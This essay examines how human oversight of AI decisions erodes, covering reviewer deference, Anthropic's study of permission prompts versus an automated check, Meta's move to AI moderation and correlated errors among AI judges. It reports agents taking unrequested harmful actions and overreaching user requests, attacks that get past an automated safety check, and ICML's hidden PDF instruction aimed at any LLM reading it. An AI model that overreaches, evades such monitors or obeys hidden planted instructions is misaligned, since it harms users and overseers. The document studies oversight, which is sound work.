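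These results make it hard to predict how much a given team of reviewers will defer. The radiologists who overruled the AI were experts doing a familiar task, whereas the participants in the heart-sound trial rated their listening skills as middling and had just heard that the aid was 96% accurate. People seem more likely to defer when they doubt themselves more than they doubt the machine. An organisation that hires cheap, inexperienced reviewers and tells them how good its AI system is may be creating those conditions.

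### Why speed and agreement pay

Suppose one of the insurer's clerks needs six minutes to check a claim properly and 30 seconds to skim and approve it. Overruling the AI system takes 20 minutes, because the clerk has to write down the reasons. If the manager counts closed claims per hour, checking lowers the clerk's count, and finding an error lowers it further. The manager sees the count immediately but may never learn about the missed errors. A clerk who rubber-stamps claims will therefore look like the most productive person on the team, although nobody has told them to work that way.

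*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes ways to assess AI agents, cites research finding that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. It concludes from this that when human approval is a formality, an agent is more autonomous than its written policy specifies.

Disagreeing with a machine can also be risky for the reviewer personally. Research covered in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) found that disagreeing with AI could increase a doctor's risk of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong has to explain why they ignored it. This gives even an attentive doctor a reason to approve a recommendation they would otherwise have questioned.

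Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and separating oversight from any benefit that comes from approval. The second recommendation is hard to follow for people who supervise their own AI agents, because they want the task finished and every question the agent asks delays it.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would become the default instead for most subscribers. The check is an AI model that allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. To justify the change, Anthropic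 published a comparison of the check with human approval.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if they did.

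Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If Anthropic had required approval from both a human reviewer and the automated check in this study, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone.

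The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue doesn't explain the whole result, because even fresh testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through. Breaks and shorter shifts might therefore have restored the catch rate to only about 17%.

The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for developers in general. Anthropic was defending a product decision, and the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so approving a dangerous command could not harm their own projects. People are presumably more careful when a command could delete their own work. But the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous commands were not subtle. I would be surprised if ordinary users caught most of them, but a rate several times higher than 13.6%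 is quite plausible.

#### Evidence from real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans Claude presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. The same people evidently do push back when they have something substantial to consider. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean they are better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

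Many users had reduced their own review before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks. When review is tedious, people can stop reading the prompts and eventually turn them off, so fewer commands get reviewed.

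Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

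The automated check can also fail. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In an evaluation by another firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the latest Claude models with malicious instructions succeeded while the check was on. But the average success rate against those models was only 0.09% without the check or other additional safeguards, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the check's effect. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

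#### When bad actions are common

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions.

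That fits the low-prevalence effect, since more than a third of the actions were overreach and nobody had time to get used to approving everything. But the tasks also differed in other ways. Yan's participants judged plain-language descriptions, such as a public post saying that the user was travelling, and needed no technical knowledge to see the problem. They spent only about eight seconds on each action, which shows that a quick review can still involve real examination if the reviewer can understand the question in the time available.

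Yan's participants felt in control regardless of how well they did. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly telling the assistant to ask them first, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. That group reported feeling about as much in control as everyone else. Surveying reviewers would therefore be a poor way to find out whether their review works.

### Is less checking sometimes well-placed trust?

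Perhaps some of these reviewers are right to check less. A developer who has watched an agent run thousands of harmless commands has some evidence that it is reliable, and reading the next thousand would waste time. On this view, reviewers check less because they have gained experience with the agent.

The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it.) One would expect fewer interruptions if experienced users had simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic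 concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

This interpretation is reasonable, and the company's internal figures support it. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

But users can interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which require more input, and someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt to give any input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* argued that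 experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, they let 91% of turns run without interruption.

People whose trust is well placed should also watch more closely where the work is difficult. Data from businesses and developers who build their own products on Anthropic's models show the opposite. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. This means that how much people check depends on practicality as well as trust.

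The February data cannot settle the question because they don't include the errors that users missed. Combined with the August experiment, though, they suggest that an experienced user who turns off the prompts loses very little. If people catch few dangerous commands by clicking through prompts, then watching the agent's work and occasionally interrupting could easily be an improvement.

Extending this conclusion to insurance or medicine would require further evidence. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review it before release. A developer can see a program fail, whereas a clerk who approves a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake. The clerk also has no work in progress to interrupt, because a refusal is a single decision. Most importantly, a developer who trusts an agent too much mainly risks their own project, while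 a clerk who does so risks harming a customer who was told that a person would check.

### How overseeing can wear down skill

Skill loss takes longer than the causes described so far, which can operate within a single afternoon. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, the human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet must still step in when the machine fails. The failures that reach the operator are also likely to be the unusual ones, which demand the most skill.

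The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 multicentre study, Budzyń and colleagues found that after AI assistance became routine, endoscopists detected fewer precancerous growths when working without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period could explain part of the decline. Schlicker and colleagues cite the study in warning that prolonged reliance on accurate AI may erode diagnostic skill. Much of the other clinical discussion is conjecture. For example, *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, an interview study, warns that clinicians could become good at operating AI systems while losing the habit of thinking independently, but it didn't measure whether this happens.

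Skill loss matters more for quiet withdrawal than the modest evidence for it might suggest, because it is much harder to reverse than tiredness, which a clerk can recover from over a weekend. If an insurer's experienced clerks have spent five years approving the AI system's proposals, and its newer clerks have never decided a claim unaided, the company cannot return to careful review just by raising the sampling rate. It would have to retrain its clerks first, and it might not realise this until the AI system went badly wrong.

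Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi use these findings to argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer." Overseeing an AI agent requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the task. But people who supervise a system that rarely needs intervention get little practice at any of these, and they learn shortcuts instead. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. People come to depend on such shortcuts because they usually work.

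Developers commonly train and evaluate AI systems using signals of human approval. A tired overseer who approves a confident summary without reading the details sends the same signal as an alert one who has checked everything. If developers treat both as success, training could favour outputs that are easy to approve, such as smooth summaries and oversimplified plans. These outputs would make careful review less likely. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and don't measure it.

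They suggest many countermeasures, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to check whether overseers are still alert. They don't expect any single one to be sufficient. All of them take working time, and people may resist some, since there is early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

#### Three objections

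Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the present problems are temporary because people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as part of a long plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change. I find this reply only partly convincing, because Anthropic's February data look a good deal like adaptation, at least among developers who use the tool constantly and can see the results.

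Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that clearer explanations and fuller records will solve the problem, but point out that a reviewer needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and that an explanation can itself become an anchor. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) supports them with a test of a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Their extra confidence is worrying because better accuracy did not justify it, though the time saved is worthwhile, especially for a team with a long queue.

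The last objection they address is that AI systems will become so well aligned with human wishes that nobody needs to oversee them. They answer that such alignment depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences cannot be relied on to produce it, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable outputs that make them less sceptical.

Anthropic's experiment poses a more immediate challenge to human review than any of these. The AI systems being checked may still make serious mistakes, but another AI system could be much better than a bored person at finding them. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, but a company that has seen its reviewers catch 14% of dangerous commands and its software catch 89% will be tempted to let the software do the reviewing instead.

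## How AI systems take over the reviewers' work

Organisations that replace their reviewers with software usually hand over one part of the job at a time. Each handover seems sensible by itself, and decisions can still be marked "reviewed" on the form throughout.

### From sorting the queue to checking the exceptions

Suppose the imaginary insurer has clerks check every decision its claims system proposes, and buys a second AI system to help them. At first the second system only sorts the queue, putting the decisions most likely to be wrong at the top. The clerks still judge each claim they open for themselves. But they work down from the top until their shift ends, so on busy days nobody opens the claims at the bottom.

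Next, the assistant drafts the decision. The clerk opens a claim and finds a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons, ready to sign. This saves a lot of typing, but the clerk used to have to work out whether a refusal was justified and now only has to find the explanation plausible.

After the clerks have signed nearly every draft for a few months, the insurer lets the assistant close claims by itself and send the clerks only those it marks as doubtful. As with any confidence threshold, the assistant's confident mistakes never reach a clerk. Eventually the doubtful claims pile up, and the insurer has another model check those too, while the remaining staff read a weekly summary.

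| What the AI assistant does | What the clerks still do | What the insurer can still truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the queue | Judge claims from the top of the list | "Our staff review claims" |
| Drafts the verdict | Read a draft and sign it | "A member of staff signs off each verdict" |
| Decides all but the exceptions | Decide the doubtful claims | "Our staff review difficult cases" |
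| Checks the exceptions too | Read a summary | "Every difficult case goes through review" |

The word "reviewed" remains in use throughout these changes because it doesn't specify who or what reviewed the claim. A clerk may have spent six minutes reading it, or a model may have processed it in a second. A customer who wants to know which happened has to ask a narrower question, such as whether a staff member read this particular claim and could have changed the result.

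The clerks' own work also helps to replace them. Developers can train the drafting model on the clerks' earlier decisions, and the insurer can then cite the clerks' signatures on the model's drafts as evidence that the model can work alone, whether or not the clerks reviewed those drafts carefully.

### Meta's move away from human moderators

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is going through these steps in public, although most of the figures come from anonymous employees or the company itself. It had already started to automate another kind of review, which checks whether new features could violate privacy or harm minors. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, published by the radio station WYSU in May 2025, reported that human evaluators had until recently carried out almost all of these checks.

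On 19 March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for moderation "over the next few years", wherever they consistently performed better than its current methods. It would rely less on outside vendors, which included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). "We'll still have people who review content," Meta added. Meta's policy page *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), updated the same day, described a transition to "AI-first enforcement" and also promised that "People Remain Central".

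Some of these commitments bind Meta much more than others. The company could dismiss nearly all its moderators and still keep its promise to have people who review content. Its promise that expert teams will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts is much stronger, because Meta would break it if software alone decided even one appeal. For removed posts, Meta promises on its policy page only that users can appeal, not that a person will decide the appeal.

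In May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had also planned a second round for November, but that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, canceled it hours before the first round began.

On 25 June the Financial Times reported that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Human moderators still usually handled users' appeals, according to Tunik-Fryz's Ukrainian article *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* (2026). The Financial Times's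 sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its aim was quality, not savings.

Meta's older software already decided many cases without a person, so the models took over half of the requests that had still gone to human reviewers, which is less than half of all moderation decisions. If moderators had been seeing one decision in ten, for example, they would now see one in twenty.

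The Guardian published accounts from Meta employees on 25 November. According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), layoffs had shrunk some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and employees said the AI systems removed legitimate posts and struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describes an employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

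Employees of a company that is cutting jobs are well placed to know that a team has disappeared, but they have reasons to be unhappy, and few of them can see how accurate the new systems are on average. Evidence from outside the company is harder to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The recorded monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the group can count only the cases it learns about, and the increase came around important political events in several countries.

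#### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta replied that in its latest tests, its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. The company had already given the Financial Times the same figures in June, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The figures are plausible, since moderators work quickly through huge queues and probably make a lot of mistakes.

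But an average can improve while some users are worse off. Suppose human moderators get 10% of posts wrong in every language. If an AI system gets 8% wrong in the major languages, which make up nine-tenths of posts, and 15% wrong in the smaller ones, its overall error rate is 8.7%. It makes 13% fewer mistakes than the human moderators overall, but 50% more on posts in the smaller languages. These error rates are invented, but a pattern like this would make both Meta's figures and its employees' complaints true.

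It is also possible that speakers of smaller languages will benefit most, because Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. Results for each language would largely settle this. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which examines Meta's content decisions, asked for something similar within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones.

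Meta announced the change on its own website, so it would be unfair to call all of it a quiet withdrawal. However, Meta gave no figures in the announcement for how much human review would remain, and the phrase "next few years" suggested a slower change than one covering half of all requests by June. Users learned that figure only because people inside the company told a newspaper.

### What happened when moderators went home in 2020

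Platforms had already tried moderating with far fewer people at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 they sent moderators home to protect their health. The period is a useful comparison because human review fell suddenly without a matching improvement in AI. The platforms also announced the change and published figures afterwards.

At YouTube, software normally flags videos and people then assess them. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that don't break the rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With few reviewers available during Covid-19, the company could either remove only what they had time to check or let the software remove more by itself. It chose the second option, knowing that the software would take down some harmless videos.

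| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the numbers of appeals and restored videos come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

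People appealed against about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the later one. A manager who watched only the rate of complaints would have concluded that nothing had changed. The higher success rate is strong evidence that accuracy fell, and YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety. The success rate doesn't show that half of all removals were wrong, because people presumably appeal more often when they have a good case.

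YouTube could see this because it put extra resources into reviewing appeals. It also limited the harm by not issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that the videos broke the rules.

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of posts Facebook acted on for hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, while the number for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*. On Instagram, actions on suicide and self-injury fell from 1.3 million to 275,000. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), the Facebook vice president in charge of this work, attributed the falls to the shortage of reviewers and the rise to better automation.

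The number of reviewers can't fully explain the changes in Facebook's self-injury count, because the count had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, before the moderators went home. Still, adding the two Facebook categories together would have shown enforcement doubling, from 11.3 million to 23.4 million, and hidden the drop in the category that depended most on human reviewers.

Facebook also lost much of its ability to measure the effects. It couldn't always offer appeals, so the number of appeals it processed fell almost to zero. It also stopped estimating how common graphic violence and adult nudity were on its platforms. It still found many mistakes without appeals. In the second quarter, it restored 533,000 posts this way after removing them under its terrorism rules.

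The software of 2020 was much cruder than today's LLMs, so its error rates are a poor guide to Meta's current ones. The more useful lesson is that YouTube's reversal rate revealed the problem because people decided the appeals. If one AI model removes a post and another decides the appeal, the reversal rate measures only how often the two models disagree, and they may both be wrong when they agree.

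### Why a second model is not an independent check

Two reviewers catch more errors than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Even models from different companies tend to go wrong on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered over 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among another set of 349 models, on questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

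Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which covers 130 models, also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others, and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself. When the grader and the model it was grading had made the same mistake, the grader marked the wrong answer as correct. An insurer that uses a strong AI model to measure the accuracy of its claims system would therefore probably overestimate it.

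Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, to choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. Pairs of models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Changing supplier made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

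Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Even a different type of AI may not be independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs repeated nearly all the errors that a specialised system for scoring work against set criteria had made with confidence.

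#### A small example

Suppose the insurer's claims system decides 10,000 claims and gets 800 of them (8%) wrong. A second model checks every claim, and it would also get 8% wrong if it decided them alone. How many of the 800 errors does it catch?

If the claims system and the checker each have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong about a claim is p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the chance that both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Dividing the sum by p gives the chance that the checker is wrong when the claims system is wrong. Subtracting that from 1 gives the checker's catch rate, (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

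| Correlation between errors | Errors the checker catches | Errors both models miss | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 736 | 64 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 589 | 211 | 74% |
| 0.56 | 324 | 476 | 40% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows, so the insurer could advertise a "92% accurate AI reviewer" in each case. At the correlation Hossain and colleagues measured, it would miss more than half of the errors it was meant to find.

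A majority vote among three models has the same weakness. If each model is right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. In the experiment, the majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone.

A clerk who is right about only 75% of claims, but whose errors are independent of the machine's, would catch 600 of the 800 errors, nearly twice as many as the correlated model. The clerk would also object to 2,300 correct decisions, compared with the model's 324, and somebody would have to sort those out. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models with fairly independent errors to six leading ones, the panel had about twice as much independent evidence, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the best three alone.

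#### How far the measurements go

Some of the measured correlation may come from the tests themselves. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues' results held up when they added random errors to the official answers and adjusted for question difficulty, but neither check would fully rule this out. Most of these studies used test questions or comparisons of text, so an insurer would have to measure the correlation on its own claims.

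Human reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. Two clerks with the same training will miss some of the same errors, and automation bias can lead them to repeat the machine's mistakes.

Checking claims against evidence is a more promising use of software than having another model judge them. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes doing this for factual claims when the agreement among a panel of AI judges looks unreliable. In experiments reported in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven judges with a verification signal improved the panel's accuracy, and the system needed to run the verification in only 12–27% of cases. An insurer, for example, could compare an insurance claim with the hospital's invoice, which doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

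### Reviewers who secretly hand their work to a chatbot

Sometimes the organisation keeps its human reviewers, but they choose to have a chatbot do their work. The log still contains a real person's name, a believable review time and well-written reasons.

AI systems began taking over this kind of work soon after chatbots became widely available. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and software trained to recognise AI-written text. These workers were summarising text rather than reviewing decisions, but researchers and companies use such marketplaces because they want human work.

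The clearest recent evidence comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers. In 2026 each reviewer worked under one of two rules. One banned LLMs entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban.

To see whether reviewers kept to the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, telling any LLM that processed the file to include two particular phrases in the review. A person reading the paper wouldn't normally see it. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

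*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers detected 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

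The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs, so the share among reviewers under the ban must be higher. The trap also missed some reviewers who broke the ban. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the chatbot's text. The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period. The organisers say the trap may have caught only the most careless cases.

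Hundreds of people broke a rule they had explicitly accepted, even though many in their field would know how to detect it and their own papers were at stake. An insurance clerk with a long queue and access to a chatbot has at least as much temptation to do the same and may see less risk.

Agarwal and colleagues decline to judge the quality of the flagged reviews, and some may have been perfectly good. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes an experiment comparing outcomes under the two rules, which could eventually show how much difference AI help makes. But even if each review is good, a conference that collects several opinions on a paper could get much the same one more than once if reviewers used similar models.

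One critic of hidden prompts, Atito, told The Transmitter (2026) that they are a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the bigger problems of peer review, and that people blame reviewers too much because they are the visible point of failure. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, called the prompts "viable and feasible". These views are compatible. Hidden prompts are an easy way to identify, even before a decision takes effect, reviewers who paste a whole file into a chatbot, but they don't give anybody more time to review, and a warned reviewer can easily avoid them.

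An insurer could try something similar by hiding an instruction in a few claim files that tells an AI to include a certain phrase, then searching the clerks' written reasons for that phrase. Only the insurer would see the result unless it chose to publish it, as ICML did. The method stops working once the insurer gives its clerks an official AI assistant, because that assistant would follow the hidden instruction too.

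### What automated review gains and loses

Critics sometimes understate the case for letting AI do the reviewing. Meta says that in early tests its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation content as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The systems can also connect signs that look harmless separately, such as a login from a new place followed by a password change. And software can review graphic violence all day without suffering. Aswad and colleagues acknowledge several potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages.

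Meta's figures come from its own tests, but they are consistent with Anthropic's finding that an automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands while human testers blocked 14%. If an organisation has promised human review, using a bored reviewer when a machine would do better means accepting avoidable harm. The organisation could reasonably change the promise, provided it tells the people who rely on it.

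Human review also has benefits that an accuracy score doesn't capture, such as providing correct answers that don't depend on AI. YouTube explained in 2020 that human review trains its systems and checks them. Meta trained its new moderation models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise, and Meta tests new systems against its most experienced reviewers. If human decisions become scarce, Meta will have fewer new examples of correct decisions and may end up using one model to grade another. Its plan to strengthen its own specialist team could prevent this if those specialists still judge enough ordinary cases.

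Accountability also becomes harder to establish. A manager can ask a clerk why they refused a claim, and can retrain or dismiss a clerk who keeps making mistakes. When a model makes the decision, responsibility is spread across the people who built it, bought it and set its thresholds, and each of them can blame someone else. The organisation can also replace the model without anyone outside noticing. Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. If a company replaced thousands of human moderators in a few weeks, people would ask how it had trained the new ones. Switching models has a similar effect on decisions but can look like an ordinary software update.

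People with unusual cases probably lose the most, because they need someone who can recognise that the normal rule doesn't fit and has the authority to make an exception. A Meta employee quoted by Dupré said that even people who know someone at the company now find it very hard to reach anyone who can help, especially with a "highly nuanced case".

Making it harder to reach a human reviewer can outweigh an improvement in accuracy. Suppose human moderators make 100 mistakes and people correct half of them on appeal, so 50 remain. An AI system that makes 13% fewer mistakes makes 87. If reaching a person has become so hard that only a third of those get corrected, 58 wrong decisions remain, 8 more than with the human moderators.

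## What logs, review times and override rates reveal

An organisation that withdraws human review usually holds the evidence itself. An insurer's computers, for example, can record the change as it happens, possibly years before a harmed customer would reveal it. How useful these records are depends on what the insurer logs and who can see them.

### What to record about each decision

A decision log needs an entry for every decision, including the ones no person saw. An insurer that logs only reviewed claims can't calculate coverage, the share of all claims that a person reviewed.

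| Field | What someone can learn from it |
|---|---|
| AI output, with model version and confidence score | What the system proposed, and whether a software update came before a change in the results |
| Route to review | Whether the claim came from a random sample, a threshold or an appeal |
| Reviewer | Whether a person or a model reviewed the claim, and how many claims each handled |
| Time opened and closed | Impossibly fast reviews and approvals in batches |
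| Evidence viewed | Whether anybody opened the hospital's invoice before refusing to pay it |
| Verdict | Overrides, approvals and claims that timed out unopened |
| Reason | Whether the explanation fits this claim or repeats the last fifty |

The reviewer field is easy to get wrong because software tends to record whose account closed the claim, which isn't necessarily who did the work. If a clerk signs a refusal that a model drafted, the entry should name both the clerk and the model. Even then, the log won't show when a clerk has secretly pasted the file into a chatbot.

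Software can fill in most of these fields almost effortlessly, but reviewers have to spend time writing their reasons. If staff review 20,000 claims a year and spend 30 seconds explaining each verdict, the explanations take about 167 hours. Many organisations save this time by asking for a reason only when the reviewer overrules the AI system, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Also asking for reasons in a random tenth of the cases where the reviewer agrees would narrow that gap and take little extra time.

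### Why changes to the settings need their own log

Suppose that on 3 March a manager at the imaginary insurer lowers the confidence threshold from 90% to 80%. From 4 March the decision log contains fewer human reviews. Someone reading only that log may conclude that claims have become simpler. A change log shows the actual cause, and can show it before any claim skips review as a result.

A useful log entry gives a setting's old and new values, when and why it was changed, and who made and approved the change. It should also include an estimate of how many fewer cases will reach a person. The insurer can work this out by running last month's claims through the old and new settings and comparing the two review queues. The same comparison would show whether a software update logged only as routine maintenance reduced human review.

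Settings other than the numbers in the selection rule also matter. Adding a "select all" box to the clerks' screen lets a clerk approve fifty claims with one click. Making "approve" the default answer has the same effect if the clerk can then confirm a whole page. Reassigning two of six reviewers to another department also reduces review, but that change normally appears in a staffing system that nobody compares with the software's history. If an outside supplier runs the model, updates to the model may not appear in any of the insurer's logs unless the contract requires notice.

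Managers can also split a large change into small ones. If only changes of more than two percentage points need a director's approval, managers can cut a sampling rate from 20% to 10% in five steps without that approval. Comparing each new rate with the rate the insurer originally promised, as well as with last month's, would expose this.

### Records that nobody can quietly edit

A log is weak evidence if the organisation can rewrite it after something goes wrong. Somebody always administers the database, so preventing every edit is difficult. Making edits visible is easier, and engineers call storage that does this tamper-evident.

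A common way to detect changes to a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a record, and changing one digit of the record produces a different string. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If a manager later changes a review time from 2 seconds to 200, the altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

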